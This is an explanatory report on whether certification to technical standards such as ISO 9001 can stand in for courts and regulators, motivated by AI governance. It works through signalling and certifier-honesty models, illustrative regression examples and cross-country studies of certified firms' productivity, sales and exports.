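# Whether conformity to technical standards can substitute for institutional enforcement in AI development

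## Standards, certification and enforcement, and what substitution would mean

A technical standard is a published document that sets criteria for a product, process or organisation. Most standards are voluntary, though a law or contract can require firms to follow them. Many firms pay an outside body to certify, or confirm in writing, that they meet a standard. Economists and management scholars have studied what firms gain from certification, especially to ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Several studies find that firms gain more in countries with weak courts and regulators.

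The finding is attractive for AI policy because standards for AI developers already exist, while many countries have no AI law or do little to enforce the law they have. If certification can substitute for weak courts in the market for machine parts, it might also substitute for absent regulators in AI development. But certification could substitute for enforcement in a weak sense, by benefiting the certified firm, without doing so in the much stronger sense of also benefiting others.

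### What a technical standard is

*Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, part of the World Bank's World Development Report for 2025, defines standards as written solutions that people use repeatedly and that more than one party recognises. It sorts them by function into measurement, compatibility and quality standards.

Measurement standards fix a common method of measuring, so that a kilogram is the same from one country to the next. Compatibility standards let parts from different makers work together, as the dimensions of freight containers do. Büthe and Mattli's *Standards for global markets* illustrates the harm their absence can do with the great fire of Baltimore, when fire companies from Washington, Philadelphia and New York mostly stood by because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Quality standards set the properties that a product, service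 or organisation needs to reach a defined level of performance or safety. The World Bank compares a measurement standard to a ruler and a quality standard to a mark on the ruler.

Compatibility standards are largely self-enforcing, since a light bulb that does not fit the socket does not sell. Quality standards lack this check because a buyer cannot tell by looking at a gas stove, for example, whether its joints will hold when the oven is hot. Economists call this information asymmetry, because the seller knows the product's quality and the buyer does not. Courts and regulators matter most where quality is hidden in this way, so whether standards can replace them is mainly a question about quality standards.

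Some quality standards apply to products and others to organisations. A product standard specifies the design or performance of a manufactured good. In Büthe and Mattli's example, a standard can specify how to build a stove's oven so that heat does not make its parts expand and leak gas. A laboratory can test whether a stove meets that standard. A management-system standard such as ISO 9001 specifies how a firm runs its processes. A stove maker that follows ISO 9001 has routines for keeping its output consistent, tracking defects and acting on customers' complaints, but ISO 9001 does not limit how much gas a stove may leak. According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Conformity Assessment*, certification to such a standard gives assurance that the organisation has a system for managing the relevant part of its work. A firm could therefore consistently make mediocre stoves and keep its certificate.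 ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, is also a management-system standard.

Usage differs on whether a compulsory standard is still a standard. Trade lawyers reserve the word for voluntary documents and use "technical regulation" when compliance is a legal duty; the World Bank calls both standards and adds "voluntary" or "mandatory". Much legislation falls in between. The World Bank cites the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which requires in broad terms that products be safe and relies on voluntary standards for much of the technical detail. Some European laws go further and presume that a firm has met the law if it follows certain standards (the "presumption of conformity"). Büthe and Mattli think that good product standards can make government regulation leaner, or even unnecessary. These are different claims, because leaner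 regulation still involves a regulator.

### One certificate, from the firm to the accreditation body

Conformity assessment is any check that a firm or product meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, classifies these checks by who does them. A stove maker can assess itself and issue a declaration. A department store that buys its stoves can send its own auditors. A body that is independent of the stove maker and has no interest in using the stoves can also do the assessment and issue a written statement, and only this kind of statement counts as certification.

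Suppose the stove maker wants an ISO 9001 certificate. It first builds a quality-management system, then audits the system internally and has its managers review the results. *How to Get ISO 9001 Certification*, a page by the consultancy 9001 Council, describes firms that do all this preparation, assess themselves and skip the certificate to save the fees. A firm that wants the certificate hires a certifier, because ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the standard but doesn't certify firms.

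ISOQAR's *The ISO 9001 audit process explained* describes the certifier's first audit as a review of documents and readiness (stage 1), followed by a full assessment of how the firm works in practice (stage 2). Auditors sample the firm's records, using at least three months' worth according to *ISO 9001 Certification*, a page by the vendor The 9000 Store. The firm must deal with any major failing before it gets the certificate. Shorter surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit in the third. The World Bank reports 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates in 2023, covering 1,250,243 sites. A new edition of the standard replaced the 2015 edition in September 2026, so all the research so far on ISO 9001's effects concerns earlier editions. Certificates to the old edition are valid until 30 September 2029, according to DNV's *ISO 9001 revision*.

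An accreditation body may check the certifier. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, and it usually comes from the national accreditation body of the country where the certifier issues the certificate. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that an unaccredited certifier may still be reputable. Global ACI (2026) is an international association above the national bodies, and it took over the work of two older associations in January 2026. Its members recognise one another's accreditations, so a certificate from one country can carry weight with a buyer in another.

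At both levels of this chain, the body being examined pays its examiner. The stove maker pays the certifier for audits, registration and yearly surveillance, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies Fee Schedule* (2018) sets fees of S$1,000 for each day of an assessor's time, S$2,000 a year for each programme, and a yearly levy of S$75 for each accredited certificate. A certifier with 1,000 accredited certificates in one programme would owe S$77,000 a year before any assessment days, S$75,000 of it through the levy. The accreditation body in Singapore therefore earns more when certifiers issue more accredited certificates.

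If the stove maker fails a later audit, it usually gets time to fix the problems. According to the Norwegian certifier DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, grounds for suspension include failing to respond adequately to identified faults and having a management system that exists largely on paper. A suspended certificate is either restored or permanently withdrawn. Another certifier, ALS, withdraws the certificate if it cannot lift the suspension within six months, according to its *Suspension or Withdrawal or Scope Reduction*.

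The heaviest penalty a certifier can impose is withdrawing the certificate. It cannot fine the stove maker, take stoves off the market or compensate a family whose kitchen has burned. The ISO/IEC vocabulary states that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee. Losing the certificate may cost the stove maker its main customer if the department store's contract requires one, but it does little harm if no buyer asks for it.

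### Institutional enforcement and how researchers measure it

Institutional enforcement means that courts, regulators and inspectors make firms keep contracts and obey rules, backed by penalties. A court can order a supplier to pay damages and seize its property if it refuses. A regulator can ban a product. In many countries an inspector can enter a factory unannounced, whereas a certifier comes at the firm's invitation and leaves when the firm ends the contract. Management scholars use the term "institutional void" for settings where the institutions that markets rely on, such as courts, regulators and credit bureaus, are missing or weak.

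The World Bank finds that many low- and middle-income countries have too few staff and laboratories, thin law on contracts and product liability, and poor coordination between agencies. It adds that weak enforcement is sometimes deliberate, because powerful firms profit from it. Where capacity is low, it argues, a compulsory standard can be more practical than lawsuits or taxes. An official who cannot measure a factory's emissions can still see whether it has installed a scrubber. The standard makes enforcement easier, but somebody still has to visit the factory. The World Bank also warns that strict compulsory standards lead to uneven enforcement and invite corruption when a country lacks the capacity to enforce them.

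Certification also depends on institutions, since it requires laboratories, trained auditors and a competent accreditation body. The World Bank reports that these too are underdeveloped in many poorer countries. A country with weak courts may well have a weak accreditation body, though its firms may be able to use certifiers accredited abroad.

Researchers mostly compare enforcement across countries using one of three measures. Rule-of-law indices, such as the one in the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, combine surveys and expert ratings of how far people trust the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Corruption scores, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, reflect experts' and business people's views of how corrupt a country's public sector is. The third measure is the number of days needed to enforce a contract, which the World Bank's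 former *Doing Business* project estimated for a standard commercial dispute, from the filing of the suit to payment.

All three measures have weaknesses. Perceptions can reflect a country's wealth or recent headlines, and courts can decide cases quickly but badly. Each measure gives one value for a whole country, although courts can differ greatly between provinces. More important here, none of them directly measures safety or environmental inspection. A study based on days in court would classify a country's institutions as strong if it settled commercial debts quickly, even if it hardly ever inspected factories.

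### Substitute, complement and full replacement

With such a number in hand, researchers can test whether certification matters more where enforcement is weak. The usual test is a regression, an equation fitted to data on many firms:

performance = a + b1(certified) + b2(institutions) + b3(certified × institutions)

"Performance" might be sales, exports or productivity. "Certified" is 1 for a firm with a certificate and 0 for a firm without one. "Institutions" is the enforcement score, with higher values for stronger enforcement. The last term, called the interaction term, multiplies the two. Subtract the equation for an uncertified firm from the equation for a certified firm in the same country, and what remains is

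effect of certification = b1 + b3(institutions)

So b3 is the amount by which the effect of certification changes when the enforcement score rises by one point. If b3 is negative, certification adds less as enforcement gets stronger, and the standard is a *substitute* for enforcement. If b3 is positive, certification adds more where enforcement is stronger, and the standard is a *complement*. (Some researchers score the weakness of institutions instead of their strength, which reverses the signs.)

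To illustrate what the test can establish, suppose that a country's enforcement score is 0 if its institutions are weak and 1 if they are strong, and that performance is a firm's output.

| Invented figures | Uncertified | Certified | Added by certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 100 | 112 | 12 |
| Strong institutions | 130 | 134 | 4 |
| Added by strong institutions | 30 | 22 | |

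The four outputs give the four coefficients: a is 100, b1 is 12, b2 is 30, and b3 is 4 minus 12, or −8. The interaction term is negative, so certification is a substitute for enforcement. But the certified firm in the weak country produces 112 and the uncertified firm in the strong country produces 130, so certification closes 12 points of the 30-point gap.

*Full replacement* is the stronger claim that a standard without enforcement achieves as much as enforcement would. It requires b1 to be at least as large as b2, whatever the value of b3. Suppose that certification added nothing in the strong country, so the certified firm there also produced 130. Then b3 would fall from −8 to −12 and certification would look like a better substitute, even though the certified firm in the weak country would still produce 112. A negative interaction can thus arise because a certificate is worth little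 in a well-governed country or because it is worth a lot in a badly governed one. A study that reports only the sign of b3 therefore does not test full replacement.

The sign of the interaction between certification and enforcement can also depend on whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose certification raised output from 100 to 110 in a country with weak enforcement and from 130 to 142 in one with strong enforcement. The gain would be larger under strong enforcement in absolute terms (12 against 10) but smaller in percentage terms (9.2 against 10 per cent), so certification would appear to be a complement to enforcement on the first measure and a substitute on the second.

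Better-run firms may be more likely to seek certification, in which case part of the 12-point gap between certified and uncertified firms existed before any audit. This selection effect alone can produce a negative b3 if only the very best firms in weak countries can afford certification while ordinary firms in strong countries get it too.

### The firm's performance and harm to others

The example concerns only the certified firm's output. Courts and regulators also protect people who never bought anything from that firm, such as the neighbours of a factory or other drivers on the road. Economists call the harm a firm does to such people a negative externality.

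Firms have a stronger commercial reason to adopt standards that reveal hidden quality than standards that limit externalities. A maker of good stoves gains when buyers can tell them from bad ones, so it has a motive to pay for a certificate and buyers have a motive to ask for one. Neither has the same motive to pay for clean air around the factory. The World Bank observes that private parties may have no strong commercial incentive even to write standards against such harm, that governments or non-profit bodies often have to take the lead, and that the resulting standards are mostly mandatory. ISO 9001 does little to fill the gap. The International Trade Centre's *SME Competitiveness Outlook 2016* describes it as a way to demonstrate that a firm can consistently meet customer and regulatory requirements. Where the law requires little, showing that a firm can meet regulatory requirements gives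 little assurance.

Researchers can use the same equation with harm on the left-hand side, measured as injuries, emissions or cases of fraud. The signs then reverse: a certificate that reduces harm has a negative b1, and a positive b3 indicates a substitute. Full replacement would mean that certified firms in a country without enforcement do no more harm than uncertified firms in a country with it. Results for output cannot settle this, because harm can get worse as output improves. If the certified firm in the weak country raises its output from 100 to 112 and its factory emits as much per stove as before, its neighbours breathe 12 per cent more of its smoke.

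## Theory: how a certificate could do the work of a court or regulator

A regression can show that certification adds more where enforcement is weak, but not why. Certification could have this effect in four ways. It can reveal quality that buyers cannot see, make contracts cheaper to write and police, improve how the firm works, or open a foreign market whose buyers and laws provide the enforcement. These mechanisms depend on different conditions, and most of them do little for people who are not party to the sale.

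### Signalling hidden quality

*Quality Signaling through Certification in Developing Countries* (Auriol and Schilizzi, 2015) divides product qualities into the standard three types: search, experience and credence. Buyers can check a search quality, such as a stove's colour, before they buy. They discover an experience quality, such as how evenly the stove bakes, by using it. They never observe a credence quality, such as how much the factory polluted. Auriol and Schilizzi think hidden quality is a far worse problem in developing countries because governments there are weak. They cite an OECD estimate that 30 per cent of the medicines on sale in parts of Asia, Latin America and Africa are counterfeit, compared with less than 1 per cent of the market by value in advanced economies.

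Suppose that half of all stove makers are good and half are bad, and that each sells one stove. Buyers would pay 100 for a stove they knew to be good and 60 for one they knew to be bad. If they cannot tell, they pay the average of 80. Now introduce a certificate that costs a good maker 10 and a bad maker 50, and suppose that buyers take certified stoves for good and all others for bad. A good maker keeps 90 with the certificate and 60 without, so it certifies. A bad maker would keep 50 with the certificate and 60 without, so it doesn't. The buyers' belief turns out to be correct. In general, the signal works if

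cost to a good firm < price difference < cost to a bad firm

which here is 10 < 40 < 50.

Certification can cost bad makers more than good ones even if the certifier charges everyone the same fee per audit. Suppose each audit costs 10, a good maker always passes, and a bad maker passes one time in five. The bad maker then needs five audits on average and pays 50. A lenient auditor who passes bad makers two times in three cuts that cost to 15. At a price of 100, the bad maker would keep 85, so it gets certified too. Once every maker has a certificate, buyers pay only 80 for a certified stove.

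| What each maker keeps | Good maker | Bad maker |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate exists | 80 | 80 |
| Strict auditor | 90 | 60 |
| Lenient auditor | 70 | 65 |

With the lenient auditor, both kinds of maker are worse off than if the certificate did not exist. Yet neither can give it up alone, because buyers would assume an uncertified stove was bad and pay 60. A certificate can therefore stay common and commercially necessary after buyers have stopped learning anything from it. A smaller lapse does less damage. If certification cost bad makers 30, a third of them would get certified and the price of a certified stove would fall to 90.

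A low certification fee can have the same effect as a lenient test. In *Imperfect Certification under Cournot Duopoly*, Grover and Bansal model a clean and a polluting producer who each decide whether to take a test that makes mistakes. In their numerical example, the clean producer passes half the time and the polluter one time in five. Only the clean producer applies if the fee is between 2.11 and about 9.8, but both apply if it is below 1.34. A government that subsidised the fee to help clean producers could therefore lead the polluter to apply too, and a certificate would no longer show that its holder is clean. A subsidy would not cause this problem if the test made no mistakes, because the polluter could never pass.

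Even the strict auditor in the stove example doesn't make the stoves any better. Good makers gain 10, bad makers lose 20, and the difference pays for the audits. Society gains if certification keeps good makers in business who could not survive on a price of 80, or if the higher price persuades bad makers to improve. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier strengthens the incentive to supply quality, though quality stays below what sellers would offer to fully informed buyers. Certification can also leave some people worse off. In a model by Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, it can cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse.

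### Cheaper contracts, better processes and foreign buyers

*Why Adopt a Standard Early When There Are No Economic Benefits?* (Ni, Melnyk and colleagues, 2016) describes how a department store can protect itself when it doubts its supplier and doubts that a court would help. The store can hold extra stock and use several suppliers, but this is expensive and the store learns nothing more about the supplier. It can inspect the factory itself, but this is also expensive, and suppliers deceive inspectors. Or it can require the supplier to be certified.

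Requiring a certificate shortens the contract, because the store can refer to a standard instead of describing every routine it expects. Ten stores that buy from the same factory can rely on one audit instead of sending ten auditors. A breach is also easier to establish, since a certificate is either valid or not, and the store can stop buying without going to a judge. This works if the store has other suppliers and the stove maker hopes for more orders, but it fails if the store has paid in advance for a shipment that never arrives, because withdrawing the certificate does not return the money. Even when it works, Ni and colleagues write, the two firms in a transaction get most of the benefits of a private standard and the general public gets only minor ones.

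Certification can also help a firm even when no buyer looks at the certificate, because preparing for the audit makes managers write down their routines and trace defects to their causes. Potoski and Prakash extend this idea to legal compliance in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. Some firms break environmental rules because they do not know them, and others do so on purpose. ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, has firms set up a system that can catch problems before they become violations, which should reduce violations caused by ignorance. Potoski and Prakash rely on outside auditors to counter deliberate violations.

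A standard improves a firm's processes only if managers use the system every day and want the result it is meant to produce. These improvements also complicate comparisons between countries. Firms in countries with weak courts may on average be worse managed, and so have more to learn from a standard. Certification would then look like a substitute for courts, even though improvements such as tidier stock-keeping perform none of a court's functions.

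The last mechanism relies on enforcement abroad. Suppose the stove maker exports to a country where courts hold importers liable for leaking stoves. The importer then has good reason to demand a certificate and to drop a supplier who loses it. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, observe that firms in poorer countries have little reason to join an environmental programme in return for lighter regulation, because regulation there is already weak. Overseas customers may give them a reason. In earlier work, Potoski and Prakash found that widespread adoption of ISO 14001 in importing countries encourages firms in exporting countries to adopt it.

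A government can apply similar pressure at its border. Ni and colleagues study the Customs-Trade Partnership against Terrorism, a voluntary security standard run by the US customs authority. Firms that don't join can face more cargo examinations and the extra charges that come with them.

Borrowed enforcement reaches only the firms that sell to the stronger market, and only the conduct that buyers or officials there care about. Auriol and Schilizzi describe a model by Baland and Duprez of a label for exports made without child labour. If the label is easy to get, adults replace children in the export factories, and children replace adults in the factories that produce for the home market. The exporters do meet the label's terms, but child labour falls much less than a visit to their factories would suggest.

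### Why a certifier would stay honest

Buyers can rely on a certificate only if the certifier would have refused it to a bad firm. But the firm pays the certifier, and in the stove example a bad maker would pay almost 40 to pass for a good one. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier that pursues both revenue and social welfare in a market where buyers cannot observe environmental quality. The more weight the certifier puts on revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead buyers.

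*Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett 2011) reports that people generally assume the profit motive itself keeps certifiers accurate. Once buyers catch a certifier lying, its certificates lose most of their value. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004) works out when this argument holds. In its model, a new producer appears in each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Buyers pay what they believe the quality to be. The certifier can measure the quality and report it for a fee, or take a bribe and report a quality of 1. Buyers learn the true quality by using the product, and after one false report they never believe the certifier again. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as lying if all future profits from honest certification are worth at least as much as one bribe.

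Suppose that measurement costs nothing and the fee is 0.25. Producers with quality above 0.5 buy the certificate, and the others sell at 0.25, the average quality of uncertified products. The certifier collects 0.25 from half of all producers, or 0.125 per period on average. If the certifier lied, a producer without a certificate could sell at 1 instead of 0.25, so it would pay a bribe of up to 0.75, which is six periods' honest profit. If one unit of money next period is worth δ today, the future profits from honest certification are worth 0.125 × δ/(1 − δ). The certifier takes the bribe if δ is below 6/7, or about 0.86, because these profits are then worth less than 0.75.

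If a second certifier takes half the business, the profits at stake are halved and the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 0.92. Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose, and tends towards a single certifier. Similar reasoning explains why producers might use a certifier instead of building their own reputations. If ten producers take turns to sell, the certifier risks the business of all ten, while each producer risks only its own sale every tenth period and would be truthful about its product only if δ were at least 0.96.

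After the auditor Andersen approved false accounts at the energy company Enron, the United States separated auditing from consulting in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, so that companies could not reward auditors with consulting work. Strausz points out that this reform may weaken honesty, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose.

The stove maker can choose among competing ISO 9001 certifiers. Economists disagree about what such competition does. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, shows that a certifier without rivals may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum, while taking much of the surplus. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the stove example, a monopolist could certify every maker and charge each of them 20. Buyers would pay 80 for a certified stove and 60 for any other, so every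 maker would be just willing to pay the fee. The monopolist would earn the same by testing honestly and charging 40 to good makers alone. A rival that tested honestly and charged 30 could take all the good makers away.

But that requires buyers to distinguish the rival's certificate from the monopolist's. If a store asks only whether its supplier has ISO 9001, a strict certifier earns nothing extra, and a lenient one attracts the firms that expect to fail elsewhere. Experiments are needed to show how far auditors actually bend to the firms that pay them. A certificate that reports only pass or fail is not necessarily a bad sign. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier who reveals less precise information is harder to corrupt, because this limits the bribes that producers will offer.

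The weakest assumption in Strausz's model is that buyers always discover a false report. If they discovered only one in ten, the certifier's future profits would have to be worth ten times as much to outweigh the same bribe. Buyers can't discover a false report about a credence quality, such as the factory's emissions, by using the stove. Reputation then restrains the certifier only if an inspector, a court or a journalist exposes the false report. Strausz notes that documented cases of capture are relatively rare, but successful capture is rarely documented.

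### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Certified firms also depend on one another, because they share the certificate's reputation and each can benefit from it without doing the required work. Potoski and Prakash therefore analyse voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members' main obligation is to do more for the environment than the law requires. In return they may use the programme's brand, which is closed to non-members and is not used up as more members use it. Their neighbours get cleaner air without giving anything in return. This makes the club account more relevant to harm than the account of certificates as signals of product quality, but somebody still has to reward the members, whether customers, banks, campaigners or regulators.

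The club's rules must be strict enough to give the brand meaning but cheap enough for firms to join. Membership can be expensive. In their earlier article, Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost of an ISO 14001 system and its audit at between $25,000 and over $100,000 per facility. Members can save money by ignoring their obligations, so a club needs outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords". *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compares more than 400 such programmes and finds that some have much more effective rules than others and that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk.

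Some scholars put less weight on sanctions. They think firms in the same industry teach each other proper conduct, or that firms fail to comply because they lack the skill, in which case training would help more than punishment. Potoski and Prakash treat the power of shared norms as an empirical question. Norms seem least likely to suffice where cheating is both profitable and hard to detect.

Even a well-run club cannot get members to do something that costs them more than membership is worth, because the most it can do is expel them. Suppose the brand earns a factory $150,000 a year and filtering its smoke costs $200,000. The factory will leave the club or cheat, however good the auditors are. A regulator can set a fine above $200,000, and the factory would have to move to leave the regulator's jurisdiction.

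A voluntary programme can also displace enforcement without serving the same function. Potoski and Prakash describe a "preemption perspective", in which firms set up such programmes to avoid new regulation by persuading the public that a problem is being dealt with. They find this plausible in some cases, and describe several programmes as greenwashing that imposes no real obligations. But they add that it cannot explain why campaign groups that distrust industry have started their own programmes in forestry and fishing. A programme that began as a way to avoid regulation may also become more serious over time.

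### Why certificates may need enforcement

In the stove example, the lenient auditor made certificates uninformative because a bad maker could get one for 15 and gain 40. A state can make them informative again by punishing false certificates, if the expected penalty is at least 25, the bad maker's net gain. The fine must then be at least 250 if the authorities catch one false certificate in ten, and 2,500 if they catch one in a hundred. The larger fine is far more than a maker earns from its stove, and a weak court may never collect it. On this argument, buyers believe a certificate only where someone punishes false ones, so standards and enforcement are complements. Grover and Bansal report a model of food certification by Liang and Jensen in which frequent monitoring, combined with a penalty for those caught, eliminates fraudulent products.

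The scandals that Strausz describes partly support this view. Sony Pictures paid a $325,000 fine for inventing favourable film reviews and attributing them to a real newspaper. The German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. In Andersen's case, however, the loss of public trust destroyed the firm. Losing a reputation can be a severe punishment once the facts become public, but in the other two cases the state imposed the penalty or had to limit the damage.

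Regulators can also make a certificate more valuable by going easier on firms that hold one. They can inspect those firms less often, for example, though this is a reward only in countries where regulators carry out inspections. Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Innes and Sam of 33/50, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8 per cent for other firms.

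Strong enforcement also makes certificates less necessary, which is the argument for substitution. Suppose a buyer of a bad stove expects to recover 30 of the lost 40 in court. Buyers will then pay 90 even for a stove they believe is bad, and a certificate adds only 10 to the price, just enough to cover its cost.

A simple example combines the two effects. Suppose enforcement ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, and courts compensate buyers for that share of their losses. Suppose also that buyers trust a local certifier's certificates to the same degree, because the same institutions punish false ones. They would fully trust a certifier that answers to a strong foreign authority, whatever the local courts are like.

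| Enforcement in the firm's country | Added to price by a local certifier | Added to price by a trusted foreign certifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With a local certifier, standards and enforcement would be complements in countries in the lower half of the range of governance quality and substitutes in the upper half. A study that fitted one straight line to all the countries could find no interaction. With a trusted foreign certifier, the two are substitutes across the whole range. Substitution should therefore be easiest to find among exporters whose certificates are backed by foreign institutions, and hardest to find in badly governed countries among firms that sell at home and use local certifiers.

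## Cross-country surveys: do certified firms gain more where institutions are weak?

Researchers have tested whether certification substitutes for institutions using surveys of thousands of firms in many countries, which record whether each firm holds a certificate. Most of these studies find that certified firms have a larger performance advantage over uncertified ones in badly governed countries. But their results for sales conflict, and some of the estimated gains are so large that they probably include differences that existed before certification.

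### Productivity, sales and exports

*The Impact of International Standards Certification on the Performance of Firms* (Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen, 2013) compares manufacturing firms in 59 developing and transition countries. It counts a firm as certified if it holds an ISO 9000, ISO 9002 or ISO 14000 certificate. Certified firms were more productive and had better sales performance, and both effects were larger where the institutions that support markets were weak. This means b3 is negative in the regression introduced earlier, so certification is a substitute for institutions.

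However, Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen attribute the largest gain to direct improvements in productivity, which help firms catch up with competitors in developed countries, and the second largest to the quality signal. This weakens the case for substitution. Firms in countries with weak courts may gain more from certification simply because they have more to learn.

Some earlier work fits this alternative. *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2006) cites an observation by Terziovski and colleagues that certification may help firms that have just begun to work on quality and burden firms that already do it well. Adding a second interaction to the regression, between certification and how far a firm lags behind the best in its industry, could separate the two explanations. If b3 then shrank to zero, the apparent substitution for institutions would be explained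 by lagging firms catching up.

Three years later, the same researchers studied exports from firms in 89 developing or transition countries in *International standards certification, institutional voids and exports from developing country firms* (Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen, 2016). Certified firms were more likely to export and exported more. Certification mattered most for firms in countries with severe institutional voids, as the theory of borrowed enforcement predicts. Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen find two channels: certified firms are more productive, and certification makes it cheaper to do business with foreign buyers.

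They also find that certification does more to help domestic firms start exporting than it does for foreign-owned firms. This comparison is useful because both kinds of firm deal with the same local courts. Buyers know the foreign parent's name, so its subsidiary has less need of a certificate to win their trust. But the parent usually brings modern management too, so the subsidiary has less to learn from the standard. The result is therefore compatible with both explanations.

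Clougherty and Grajek study trade between countries instead of the performance of firms. They use figures that OECD members reported for 1995 to 2002 to test whether the spread of ISO 9000 in a country changes its trade and foreign direct investment with each partner. They expect the certificate to signal quality, give firms in different countries a common language for their procedures, and help them settle conflicts. The spread of ISO 9000 increased exports and attracted foreign investment in developing countries but had no effect in developed countries.

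This again looks like substitution, with two reservations. OECD members reported the data, so the trading partner was usually a fairly rich country with working courts, and the result is weak evidence about trade between two badly governed countries. Causation may also run from exports to certification. Clougherty and Grajek note that ISO 9000 spread partly because multinationals require it of their suppliers, so a country that was winning export orders for other reasons would also gain certificates.

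Clougherty and Grajek leave internal improvements out of their analysis because earlier studies had found mixed results. In one of these, German quality managers reported very little change in quality or efficiency. Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen, by contrast, found that productivity accounted for the largest gain. The two pairs of researchers report a similar pattern across countries but explain it by different mechanisms, and only Clougherty and Grajek's resembles the work of a court.

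### Corruption and the value of the signal

A buyer has less reason to trust a certificate in a country where officials and auditors take bribes, so differences in corruption can help test whether certification works as a signal. *ISO Certification, Corruption and Firm Performance* (2013), an unpublished manuscript, uses World Bank Enterprise Surveys from 2006 to 2011 covering over 40,000 firms in 115 countries. Most of the firms were small or medium-sized, and about 20 per cent held at least one ISO certificate. The manuscript first compares certified and uncertified firms directly, then uses regressions that control for industry and each country's macroeconomic conditions.

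Certified firms had higher labour productivity (output per worker) and faster sales growth. The link with productivity was highly significant at every level of corruption, but the link with sales growth was not statistically significant for firms in highly corrupt environments.

*ISO Certification, Corruption and Firm Performance* attributes the split to two mechanisms. Labour productivity depends mostly on how the firm operates, so a standard that improves routines should raise it anywhere. Sales also depend on whether customers believe the certificate, and in a very corrupt country they may not. The stove market with the lenient auditor was such a case. On this reading, certification can improve a firm even where institutions are weak, but it is a more effective signal to customers where they are strong.

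That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the results. If well-run firms seek certification everywhere, certified firms will be more productive at every level of corruption even if they learn nothing from the standard. Selection may also distort the productivity result more than the sales result, because a firm's long-standing efficiency raises its productivity level in any survey but has less effect on its recent sales growth. Finally, sales in a very corrupt country may depend on connections, so a buyer who believes the certificate could still order from a better-connected firm.

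The loss of significance also does not by itself show that corruption changes the effect. Suppose certified firms grow 3 percentage points faster in both groups of countries, with a margin of error of 2 points in the less corrupt group and 4 points in the more corrupt one. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, although the two are identical. To show that corruption matters, researchers must test the difference between the two groups, using the interaction term.

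Ullah, Wei and Zhu (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Can a signal mitigate a dilemma?*, a later study based on the same survey programme. Using data on 93,570 firms in 141 mostly developing countries, they find that certification helps sales grow and that its value as a signal increases with corruption. They measure corruption both for the country and for the individual firm. The firm-level measure helps because two firms in the same country can face very different officials, but it is imperfect because a fast-growing firm may attract more demands for bribes. They also find that certification moderates corrupt activity in corrupt environments.

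| Study | Sample | Measure of institutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen, 2013 | Manufacturers in 59 countries | Market-supporting institutions | Larger gains in productivity and sales where institutions are weak |
| Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen, 2016 | Firms in 89 countries | Institutional voids | Certification matters more for exporting where voids are severe |
| Clougherty and Grajek | Pairs of countries, 1995–2002 | Developed or developing country | More exports and inward investment in developing countries only |
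| *ISO Certification, Corruption and Firm Performance* | Over 40,000 firms in 115 countries | Corruption | Productivity link at every level; no significant sales link where corruption is high |
| Ullah and colleagues | 93,570 firms in 141 countries | Corruption, by firm and country | Larger gain in sales growth where corruption is high |

The 2023 study deserves more weight than the manuscript because it covers more than twice as many firms and appeared in a journal. Like the two studies by Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen, it supports substitution, which is the more common finding. Still, two analyses of the same survey programme reach opposite conclusions about whether corruption increases or reduces the benefit of a certificate to sales, so the answer evidently depends on the sample and the method.

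All of these studies measure how certified firms perform. The two by Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen also leave out developed countries, so the institutions they treat as "strong" are strong only compared with those of other developing or transition countries. Their results cannot show whether a certified firm in a badly governed country does as well as an uncertified firm in a country with reliable courts, as it would have to if certification fully replaced institutional enforcement.

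### Are the largest estimates credible?

*Management Standard Certification and Firm productivity* (Goedhuys and Mohnen, 2017) finds that certification raises productivity in African manufacturing and services firms. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms’ Performance*, a literature review for its 2025 World Development Report, puts the gain in labour productivity at 75 per cent in manufacturing and 50 per cent in services. These figures come from Goedhuys and Mohnen's 2016 working paper, which covered 55 African countries, while the published version covers 41.

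A gain of 75 per cent means that 100 workers produce as much as 175 did before. Other surveys also report large differences. The American think tank ITIF (2017) cites an analysis of 3,000 Vietnamese manufacturers in which firms certified to standards such as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 were 69 per cent more productive than others between 2011 and 2015. But comparing two groups of firms does not show that certification caused the difference.

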